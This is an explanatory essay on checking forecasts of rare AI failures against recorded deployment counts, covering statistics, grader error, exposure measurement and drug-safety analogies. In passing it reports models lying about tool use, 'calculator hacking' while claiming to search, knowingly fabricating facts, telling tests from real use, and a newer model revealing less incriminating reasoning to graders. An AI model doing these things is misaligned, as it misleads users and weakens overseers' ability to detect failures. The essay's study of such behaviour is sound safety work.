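# Observed deployment failure counts as imperfect ground truth for AI tail risk

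## Why a count of known failures is not the failure rate

The tail risk of an AI model is the risk from failures that are very rare per use but serious, or that become numerous once enough people use the model. A failure here is one output or action that meets a written definition of some harm, such as usable instructions for making a poison gas or the deletion of files the user wanted to keep. Developers can estimate before release how often a given failure will happen, then compare the estimate with the failures that come to light after release. This comparison is imperfect because some failures never come to light, and nobody knows directly how many.

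The true failure rate is the number of failures, seen or unseen, divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, measured in a stated unit such as conversations. The recorded count is the number of failures that people have noticed, confirmed and entered in a record by a given date. A forecast is about the true failure rate, but after release a developer has only the recorded count.

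### Where a forecast of a rare failure comes from

A forecast that anyone can check gives a rate, such as the number of failures of a defined kind per million conversations. The obvious way to estimate that rate is to run the model on a large sample of test conversations and count the failures. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is about e^(−nr), which drops to 5% when nr is about 3. A test of n conversations with no failures therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Even if a million test conversations produce no failures, the true rate could still be three per million, which would mean about 300 failures in the first 100 million conversations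 after release.

Larger samples help only up to a point. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased model answer real past conversations and counted the failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of this approach at about one failure in 200,000 messages. The probabilities of interest can be far smaller. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives a range from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, where plain sampling takes an impractical amount of computing.

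When failures are very rare, researchers have to sample in a way that makes them more common, or extrapolate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) take the first approach in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sample from that version, which produces harmful outputs much more often. They weight each harmful output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. On their benchmarks, the weighted estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

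Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of test queries to deployment. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They take the ten riskiest queries, fit a line to how the extremes grow with the number of queries (on a transformed scale), and extend the line to the number of queries in deployment. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

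That accuracy is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but if a forecast of one failure per million were no more accurate, the true rate could be anywhere from one in ten million to one in 100,000. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and nothing guarantees that they do. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, with no attempt to trick the model, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

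There are good reasons to check a forecast against real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that an underestimate can hide a real failure mode and an overestimate can send auditors after the wrong problem. Some failures will also have no forecast. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, at the present scale of use, events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

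### From failures to a recorded count

When there are many independent opportunities for failure, each with a tiny chance of producing one, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected number. A process that averages 100 failures a quarter will usually produce between 80 and 120, while one that averages 6 will occasionally produce 2 or 11.

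In an example from Angell and colleagues, an AI model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, so it produces one harmful output a day on average. Under the Poisson model, about 37% of days would have no harmful outputs, so one such day is very weak evidence that the AI model is safe. The Poisson model breaks down when failures cluster, for instance when one user finds a trick that works and repeats it fifty times. Counts then vary more than the square-root rule predicts.

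The next step is to let some failures slip away. In the standard treatment, which *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) sets out, the true number of events is Poisson and each event has some probability of getting reported. The reported count is then Poisson too, with a mean equal to the true mean multiplied by that probability. For AI failures, call this the recording probability: the chance that a failure which occurred is in the recorded count by a given date. Adding the entries that should never have been in the record gives the central equation:

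**expected recorded count = exposure × true failure rate × recording probability + false alarms counted as failures**

Even if there are no false alarms and the exposure is known, the count can only be used to estimate the product of the failure rate and the probability that a failure is recorded. If one model fails twice as often as another but its monitoring records half as large a share of failures, both produce the same count on average. Estimating the failure rate separately requires information beyond the count. For example, *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) uses covariates, which are measured circumstances that plausibly affect how much gets reported, to estimate how severe the under-reporting is.

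The same problem affects public tallies of AI incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw incident count combines how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often that use leads to harm. For example, they roughly estimate that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought support on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate per conversation fell by nearly half even though the number of failures rose.

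After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite stories, an OECD database built from news reports held one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. These counts are only loosely comparable to the estimates in the millions, because news reports mostly cover conversations that ended in physical harm, and the estimates assume that OpenAI's published figures hold for other companies' chatbots. But even if the estimates were a hundred times too high, the database would contain a tiny fraction of the failures.

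A single recording probability hides several separate steps, and each of them can lose failures:

- The conversation has to be in traffic that the developer can review. Privacy settings and business contracts put some of it out of reach; Williams and colleagues had to leave several kinds of ChatGPT use out of their study.
- Someone or something has to notice the failure. This could be a user, a member of staff, or a grader, meaning a model or classifier that labels outputs as failures or not.
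- The record has to arrive before the cut-off date. A failure from the last week of a quarter may take a month to reach the people who keep the count.

The false-alarm term raises the count instead, and when failures are rare it can easily be much larger than everything else in the count. Even a grader that wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 100,000 would produce 600 false alarms over 60 million conversations, possibly on top of a few dozen real failures. Having people confirm each flag can bring the term close to zero, but it takes a lot of reading.

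### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer forecasts 1 failure per million conversations. Users hold 100 million conversations in the first quarter after release, so the forecast implies about 100 failures. Human reviewers confirm 6. If those were the only failures, the rate would be 0.06 per million, about 17 times below the forecast. The developer can't conclude from this count that the model is far safer than expected, because reviewers may have missed other failures.

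Suppose that the developer can review 60% of the traffic, that its detector catches 50% of the failures in that traffic, and that 70% of those are recorded by the cut-off date. Suppose also that the human reviewers make no mistakes, so the false-alarm term is zero. The recording probability is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21. Multiplying the 100 million conversations by this probability gives an effective exposure of 21 million. Six failures in 21 million conversations is about 0.29 per million. By this estimate, the model failed about 29 times in the quarter, and about 23 of those failures are missing from the record. The forecast still looks too high, but by a factor of 3.5.

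The estimate of 0.29 per million is uncertain because it rests on only 6 recorded failures. A 95% Poisson confidence interval for the expected count runs from about 2.2 to 13.1. Dividing by the effective exposure gives 0.10 to 0.62 per million, which excludes the forecast of 1. However, this interval treats the recording probability of 0.21 as exact. If the detector catches one failure in seven rather than one in two, the recording probability is 0.06 and the estimate rises to 1 per million, which matches the forecast. I expect most of the argument over a result like this to be about the detector, since the 6 and the 100 million are easier to agree on. Bayesian updating can carry uncertainty about the recording probability through to the final estimate.

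The multiplication also depends on two assumptions. One is that failures are as common in reviewed traffic as in the rest. If failures are instead three times as common in the 40% of traffic that the developer cannot review, perhaps because businesses run longer and riskier tasks there, only a third of all failures happen where the detector can find them. The recording probability then falls to about 0.12, and the corrected rate rises to 0.51 per million.

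The other assumption is that the links are independent, meaning that passing one link does not change a failure's chances at the next. This is probably false, because blatant failures are both easier to catch and quicker to confirm. Suppose half of all failures are blatant, with a 90% chance of detection and, once caught, a 95% chance of timely entry. For the subtle half, those chances are 10% and 45%. The simple averages are still 50% and 70%, but the recording probability is now 0.27, and the corrected rate drops to 0.22 per million. A developer can avoid this error by measuring each link only on the failures that passed the previous one.

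### The same problem in drug safety

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harms after they go on sale. Its modern form grew out of the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative first sold in 1956 harmed an estimated 12,000 infants (Alvaro, Müller and colleagues, 2025, *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*). Testing before approval is not enough because trials study relatively few, selected people for a short time, and some side effects emerge only in wider and longer use (WHO, *Regulation and Prequalification*). For medicines the EU approved between 2011 and 2023, excluding those for rare diseases, the median number of people studied before approval was 1,787 (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026, *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*). By the rule of three, if a trial programme of that size finds no cases of a particular harm, it still cannot rule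 out a risk of one in 600.

After a medicine is approved, much of the evidence about its harms comes from spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients choose to send in when they suspect a harm. The number of people who took the medicine is often uncertain as well. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns users of its public database that they cannot use the reports to work out how often a harm occurs. It also warns that the reports include duplicates and unverified claims, which are the false alarms in the central equation.

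*Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* (Caster, Norén and Edwards, 2014) uses the term "reporting coverage" for the share of real cases that someone reports, which corresponds to the recording probability. Its example is narcolepsy after the swine flu vaccine Pandemrix. By mid-August 2010, the Finnish authorities had one report among 688,566 vaccinated people aged 4 to 19, or about 1.5 per million. An epidemiological study found 46 cases in the same group, or 67 per million, so reporting coverage was about 2%.

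Caster and colleagues treat reports divided by exposures as a lower limit on the risk, provided that the reports are genuine. For a very rare harm, a single misdiagnosis can invalidate that limit. They also show that someone who is sure coverage is below some value can raise the limit by dividing it by that value, even without knowing the exact coverage. In the invented example, a developer who could defend only the claim that it records fewer than half of all failures would get a lower limit of 0.12 per million, twice the face-value rate, before any allowance for chance.

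## Forecasts compared with rates measured in production

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested release forecasts directly by estimating how often a model would misbehave, then measuring how often it did in production traffic, meaning the real conversations and tasks that a released model handles. Their measure is better than a count of complaints because a grader read a sample of conversations whether or not anyone had noticed a problem, but it is still not the true failure rate.

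### Replaying old conversations with a new model

To simulate a release, the researchers take recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader built on GPT-5 Thinking checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader with the same instructions checks replies from real traffic, and the share it flags is the outcome.

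The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or extremist propaganda, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing tool results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but the team did not look at the production results until the next day.

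Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for the model to detect, and detecting one could change its behaviour. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of production traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, according to OpenAI. It labelled close to 100% of traditional evaluations as tests.

### How close the forecasts came

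The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The simulation also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the production rate for a disallowed-content category changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one release to the next. The baseline was OpenAI's "challenging prompts" evaluation, which consists of production prompts that earlier models had handled badly. It was right in 7 of the 13 cases (54%). Three of its six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the challenging prompts, so the evaluation predicted no direction.

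It is easier to forecast whether a failure rate will rise or fall than to forecast the rate itself. The directional test compares simulated rates for the old and new models, so a bias that affects both simulations equally doesn't change the predicted direction. For GPT-5.1, the simulation predicted that harassment would rise from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000 replies, and in production it rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The predicted direction was correct, but the forecast of 38.6 was little more than half the measured rate.

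OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on this kind of relative comparison. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, simulated replies from GPT-6 Astra were flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 times for its predecessor. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about risk inside the company, because outside users have different tasks.

Forecasting the level of a rate was harder. The team's main hypothesis was that simulation would beat a naive forecast that each category would stay at the previous model's measured rate. The GPT-5.4 results did not support this (p = 0.66). The table shows rates for six of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

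| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Simulation did well where behaviour changed a lot, as with lying about tools. It had a smaller error than a forecast of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less, because a "no change" forecast is already close to correct when little changes.

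The formal test also gives most of its weight to common misbehaviour. It scores a forecast by how improbable the forecast made the observed count, averaged over all replies, so a category with hundreds of cases per 100,000 can outweigh one with five. The simulation's score fell further behind the naive forecast's on fabricated facts alone than it did across all categories combined. The simulation underestimated extremism by a factor of 3.5, but this hardly affected its score. A developer who cares about rare failures should therefore examine each category separately.

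The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. In a sample of about 700,000 replies, these rates correspond to about 12 cases and nearly 250, a difference too large to be due to chance.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own production conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any remaining gap between simulated and measured rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors, including this one, were simulation errors. The researchers suspect their sampling software, which differed from the software that served real users and which they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful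 simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Outsiders can make forecasts like these too, but less accurately. When the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outsiders also still need the developer's logs to check whether a forecast was right.

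### What the measured rate leaves unknown

The "realized rate" in this study is the share of production replies that the grader flagged. It depends on the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of true failures that it flags, and on its false alarms. For rare failures, the central equation divided by exposure becomes

**flagged rate ≈ sensitivity × true failure rate + false-alarm rate**

Suppose the true failure rate is 20 per 100,000 in the simulation and 40 in production, so the forecast is too low by a factor of two. A grader that catches half of all failures and raises no false alarms would report 10 and 20. The ratio is still two because the grader misses the same share of failures in both settings. A perfect grader would give the same ratio, so close agreement between forecast and outcome is no evidence that the grader catches most failures.

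False alarms don't cancel in a ratio. If the same grader also wrongly flags 30 harmless replies per 100,000, it reports rates of 40 and 50, and the forecast seems to be off by only 25%. A noisy grader can therefore make a poor forecast look good, and correcting for this requires separate estimates of the grader's errors.

The grader's errors also fail to cancel out if they differ from one set of material to another. OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms for fabricated facts, perhaps more for one model than for another. Fabricated facts were the category that contributed most to the simulation's failure in the GPT-5.4 test.

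For several failure categories, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. A reply counts as a fabricated fact, for example, only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the claim was untrue. If a new model reveals less in its reasoning, the grader will miss more failures in both the simulation and production, and the forecast will still look accurate. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

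The forecast and the outcome also have to refer to the same event. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast that about 56 replies per 100,000 would potentially break its harassment policy. That figure covers the model alone, and OpenAI expects fewer violations in production, where other safeguards also operate. The rate of harassing replies that reached users could therefore be well below 56 per 100,000 even if the forecast was accurate.

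### Zero counts and rates that move

Rare categories often produce no cases at all in a sample, which makes ratios useless. If a simulation finds 0 failures in 100,000 replies and production has 4 in 100,000, the forecast is wrong by an infinite factor. Williams and colleagues avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces the raw rate K/N (K failures in N replies) with

**(K + ½) / (N + 1)**

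The smoothed rate is the average of the plausible rates after seeing the data, starting from a standard, deliberately vague distribution over rates. In the example, the smoothed rates are 0.5 and 4.5 per 100,000, so the error is a factor of 9.

The error factor of 9 could be due to chance. If the two true rates were identical, all four failures would still occur in the production sample one time in 16. When the simulation produces no failures, the factor also depends partly on the number of replies simulated. Zero failures in a million replies would give a smoothed rate of 0.05 per 100,000 and an error factor of 90. The larger factor is reasonable because a million replies without a failure is a stronger claim of safety.

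Even a well-measured rate may change over time. Williams and colleagues compared how much rates varied from week to week within one release with how much they changed between adjacent releases. For the median category, the variation within a release was larger. Switching models made more difference only in the most changeable categories. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as edits to the system prompt, so users in the eighth week may have had a slightly different system from users in the first.

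It is hard to speak of one true failure rate for a model, because the rate depends on the model's instructions, its mix of users and the period measured. For GPT-5.4, that period ran from 7 to 21 days after release. If a failure occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies for six weeks and 30 times per 100,000 for the next six, a forecast of 20 is exactly right for the whole period, but a developer who checked it in the first month would find it was twice the measured rate. A Poisson confidence interval would not account for this change, because it covers only chance variation around a fixed rate. A forecast should therefore name its period in advance, and a check should report rates by week as well as in total.

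### What a large sample can still miss

The team also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in production at a rate of about 0.003% or more, roughly one reply in 35,000. An audit of the GPT-5.4 conversations found none. The threshold comes from the sample size of 700,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

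The calculation assumes that the audit always detects a new behaviour that appears ten times or more. The evidence for this is limited. The audit did detect calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, but only in retrospect, and that behaviour was fairly common. If the audit detected only half of the individual cases and still needed ten to identify the behaviour, its chance of missing a behaviour at the threshold would rise from 0.5% to about 46%.

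Samples of this size are of little use for rarer failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is just under 10%.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues try to predict these rarer failures by extrapolating from the ten riskiest test queries. They fit a line to these queries' scores, −log(−log p), where p is the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour. They assume that every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score by about the same amount, as extreme-value theory predicts for many distributions.

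Suppose that one test query in 100 scores at least −2.0, which corresponds to a 0.06% chance of a harmful reply, and that one in 1,000 scores at least −1.5, or 1.1%. The score rises by 0.5 for each factor of ten, so one query in 100,000 should score at least −0.5, or a 19% chance. The developer has forecast a serious weakness without having seen any query with more than about a 1% chance of a harmful reply.

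Across the tests on dangerous chemicals and biological agents, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, so it more often overestimated the risk. But the "deployments" in these tests were sets of up to 90,000 queries that another AI model had written, not real traffic, and the test queries came from the same source.

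Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain the lean towards caution and show when it disappears. They split the forecast's error into three parts:

- **Noise in the ranking.** The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test queries as a one-in-1,000 query. On a logarithmic scale, such a query is on average rarer than that, by a factor of about 1.8. The line therefore has risk growing too fast, and the forecast usually comes out too high.
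- **Curvature.** The true relationship may bend away from a straight line, in either direction.
- **A missing type of query.** If some rare kind of input is far riskier than the rest and the test set happens to contain none of it, the line describes only the ordinary inputs. The forecast then comes out too low, sometimes by a lot.

The abstract of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, which describes the same analysis, calls over-prediction the "safety-favorable direction". But when Schwarzer and Niekum used real prompts, taken from WildChat and marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the simulated deployment was only eight times the size of the test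 set. The queries in the Jones tests were probably more alike, since each set came from one prompt about one substance, so a test set would be less likely to miss a type of query that appears in deployment.

The proposed remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits it. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training needs safeguards because a model can also become more predictable by getting worse. Without safeguards, the forecast improved but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

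### Which parts a deployment count can check

A developer cannot use a count of production failures to check a forecast of the riskiest query's probability of failure, or of how many queries fail more than, say, half the time. Each query usually gets only one reply in production, so the count doesn't directly measure any query's probability of failure. To check either forecast, the developer would have to take stored queries from production and sample many replies to each.

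Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one failure across all queries, which a developer can test against a count of failures if use is heavy enough. When each query's risk is small, a 95% chance of at least one failure corresponds to about three expected failures, as in the rule of three. If the developer records one failure in five, it should expect to record 0.6 failures, and there is a 55% chance that it records none. Recording none would then be almost no evidence against the forecast. With ten times as many queries of the same kind, the developer should expect to record six failures, and the chance of recording none would be only 0.25%.

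If the failure count is higher than the forecast, the extrapolation may have been wrong, or users' queries may have differed from the testers'. The count alone isn't enough to tell which. To find out, the developer could draw new test queries from production and repeat the extrapolation, much as Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations.

These comparisons require an estimate of how many relevant queries the model received. The number of queries in a Jones forecast includes only queries like those in the test, such as attempts to get instructions for making chlorine gas. A developer may know that users held 100 million conversations last quarter but have only a rough idea of how many contained such an attempt.

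## Measuring exposure when usage data are incomplete

Six failures would be alarming in a thousand conversations but reassuring in a hundred million, so interpreting a failure count requires knowing how much the system was used. For AI systems, this is often hard to determine. Companies rarely publish detailed usage figures, and even a developer with complete logs has to decide what to count.

### Choosing the unit

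A developer could divide the number of failures by the number of users, conversations or messages. For agents, which carry out tasks with software, it could also divide by hours of work or tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command.

Measuring by share of users or share of messages can change which problem looks more common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. As shares of messages, the figures are 0.05% for suicidal thoughts and 0.03% for attachment, although the 0.05% also includes implicit signs. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week, as ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million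 people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported.

Conversations are a convenient unit of exposure, but they are not equally risky. A chat of 200 messages has more chances to go wrong than a chat of four, and perhaps a higher chance per message. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. Counting messages has a different drawback. Signs of risk can build up across many messages, as OpenAI has also pointed out, so a reply that looks harmless on its own may be a failure in context.

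When agents work at different speeds, comparing their safety per hour can give a different result from comparing it per call. Suppose an old agent makes 50 tool calls an hour and a new one makes 200, and both delete the wrong files once per 100,000 calls. They are equally safe per call, but the new agent's hourly failure rate is four times higher, with a deletion every 500 hours instead of every 2,000. If both need the same number of calls to finish a task, they are also equally safe per task.

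All these units include use in which the failure could not have happened. A conversation about spreadsheet formulas provides no evidence about how a model responds to suicidal thoughts. In an invented example, a product triples its traffic, mostly by attracting office workers.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 million | 300 million |
| Conversations about self-harm | 100,000 | 120,000 |
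| Failures in those conversations | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Failures per million conversations | 10 | 6 |
| Failures per 1,000 conversations about self-harm | 10 | 15 |

The rate per conversation fell by 40% while the rate per opportunity rose by 50%. A simple identity connects them:

**failures per conversation = share of conversations with an opportunity × failures per opportunity**

The share of conversations about self-harm fell from 0.1% to 0.04%, which hid the fact that the model had become worse at handling them.

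A forecast should be checked using the same denominator it was made with, which is all replies for Williams and colleagues but only the relevant queries for Jones and colleagues. Relevant queries are usually counted by a classifier, which makes errors. If half of the 120,000 conversations in the example were wrongly flagged as relevant, the true rate per opportunity would be 30 per 1,000 instead of 15.

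### Estimating exposure from public figures

People outside the company have to estimate exposure without logs. Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a question that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event to count and a timeframe. In their self-harm question, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them in one of these conversations, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

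The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately from the best evidence available. The framework ranks evidence in four tiers:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source.
2. A combination of partial or indirect sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

A failure rate is only as reliable as the weaker of its two estimates, the failure count and the exposure. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, abstain on whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms are becoming more successful. The exposure would be the number of attempted attacks, but most failed attempts go unreported. Counting firms is easier, but the number of firms is a poor guide to how often each one is attacked. A chatbot developer has an advantage because its logs can contain the dangerous requests that the model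 refused.

For the self-harm question, they estimated US chatbot use indirectly. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, used its share of web traffic to scale up to all chatbots, and kept the roughly 18% of users in the US. The result was about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Applying OpenAI's 0.15% rate to each week's users gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

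The failure estimates are based on OpenAI's published test results. They assume that 60% of relevant conversations had undesired responses until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Under these assumptions, there were 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, and the rate per relevant conversation fell from 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, about 0.56 of its earlier value.

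### Testing the self-harm estimate

The exposure estimate has little effect on that fall. Mengesha and colleagues calculated failures by multiplying exposure by an assumed failure percentage, so dividing those failures by exposure mostly gives back the assumed percentage. If use grew steadily through 2025, about 44% of the year's relevant conversations happened before August, 20% in August and September, and 36% after that. The average failure rate is then 0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8%, which is 33%.

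The result therefore depends on the test percentages. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. If failures in production were a tenth as common as failures in the tests, both yearly totals would be ten times too high, but the rate would still have fallen by the same proportion.

The estimated fall would be too large if models improved more in tests than in real use. The last step, from 20% to 8%, has some support: OpenAI estimated that its October update and other safeguards had cut the rate of non-compliant responses on self-harm by 65%. The evidence for the full drop from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%, is weaker. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult self-harm conversations found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from the older GPT-4o. If a 52% reduction had applied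 from August onwards, the average rate for 2025 would be about 43%, or 0.71 of the 2024 rate.

Another assumption is that ChatGPT's figures hold for other chatbots. If a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 took place on other products, and their failure rate stayed at 60%, the overall rate would be 42%, or 0.70 of its earlier value. Some groups could also have worse outcomes than the average. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, who are also drawn to companion chatbots that tend to agree with their users. They suggest analysing teenagers and these products separately.

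Conversations also may not scale with weekly users. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of people, so the 4 million and 12 million are counts of person-weeks. Someone who returns to the subject every night for a week counts once. If users in distress held one relevant conversation a week in 2024 and two in 2025, exposure would have risen sixfold instead of threefold. Estimated failures in 2025 would also have doubled, to 8 million, leaving the rate unchanged. Applying a percentage from October 2025 to users in early 2024 creates a similar problem, since the share of users in distress may have changed.

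### Combining the uncertainties

Mengesha and colleagues give each estimate an uncertainty factor, u. The true value has a 95% chance of being between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. They use a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve. This distribution suits quantities that must be positive and whose estimates could be wrong by a large multiple.

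Taking logarithms turns multiplication and division into addition and subtraction. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty factor for a ratio or product follows from

**(ln u)² = (ln u₁)² + (ln u₂)² + …**

with one term for each estimate. The comparison between years has four: harm and exposure in 2024, and harm and exposure in 2025. The analysis uses a factor of 2 for each harm estimate and 1.5 for each exposure estimate, which combine to a factor of about 3.1. The rate in 2025 could therefore be anywhere from 0.18 to 1.7 times the rate in 2024.

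These inputs imply an 82% chance that the rate fell by more than about 5% and a 14% chance that it rose by more than that. The framework's weights reflect less confidence because they include a penalty for uncertainty about a trend's direction. They are 58.6% for "mitigating" (more use, lower rate), 9.8% for "escalating" (a rising rate without falling use) and 31.6% for "unclassifiable".

The assumption of independent errors fits poorly here, because the harm estimates were calculated from the exposure estimates. When the two are drawn independently, about 11% of draws for 2024 have more failing conversations than total conversations. If the factor of 2 for harm already includes the factor of 1.5 for exposure, the factor for the failure percentage alone is about 1.75. The range for the change in the rate then narrows to between 0.25 and 1.2.

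The same formula can help a developer decide whether to work on finding failures or on measuring use. For a count of k independent failures, the uncertainty factor is roughly e^(1.96/√k), or 2.2 for 6 failures and 1.2 for 100. If the exposure estimate has an uncertainty factor of 1.5, the combined factors are about 2.5 and 1.6. Better usage data would therefore hardly help with 6 failures, but with 100, exposure is the main source of uncertainty.

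### When failures cluster

These factors for counts are too small if failures cluster. Suppose a developer records 60 failures, ten from each of six users. A Poisson interval for 60 independent failures runs from about 46 to 77. But if each user found one weakness and triggered it ten times, there were only six independent events. The interval for six events is 2.2 to 13.1, and multiplying by ten failures per event gives 22 to 131 failures.

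Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. When failures come in independent clusters, one can estimate the ratio of the variance to its Poisson value by dividing the sum of the squared cluster sizes by the total count. If one user accounts for 50 of the 60 failures and ten others for one each, the ratio is (50² + 10)/60, or about 42, so the standard deviation is about 6.5 times its Poisson value.

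A faulty configuration can have a similar effect across many users. For example, if a model normally produces about 20 failures a quarter, but a bad system prompt at a large business customer adds 200 more in one quarter out of ten, the average is 40. A Poisson model with that average predicts between 28 and 53 failures in 95% of quarters, but almost every quarter would fall outside that range, with a count near 20 or 220.

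More traffic doesn't solve the problem when the underlying failure rate varies. If the rate's standard deviation is 30% of its mean, the variance of the failure count is the mean count plus (0.3 × mean count)². With a mean of 100 failures, the count's standard deviation is about 32 instead of the Poisson value of 10. With a mean of 10,000, it is about 3,000 instead of 100.

Developers should therefore report how many users and configurations the failures came from. They can also calculate intervals by resampling whole users rather than individual failures, although this works badly with only six users.

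### Drug sales and miles driven

An AI company that knows only how much computing it sold has a problem similar to that of drug-safety specialists, who often have to estimate exposure from sales. They can divide the amount of a drug sold by a standard daily dose to get days of treatment, but this does not give the number of patients. If a company sells 36.5 million daily doses, 100,000 people may have taken the medicine for a year, or 1.2 million for a month. A harm that occurs only in the first weeks of treatment would have 12 times as many opportunities to occur in the second case. Prescription records are better because they link doses to patients, though some patients never take the medicine.

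Automated driving measures exposure in miles, a more precise unit. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

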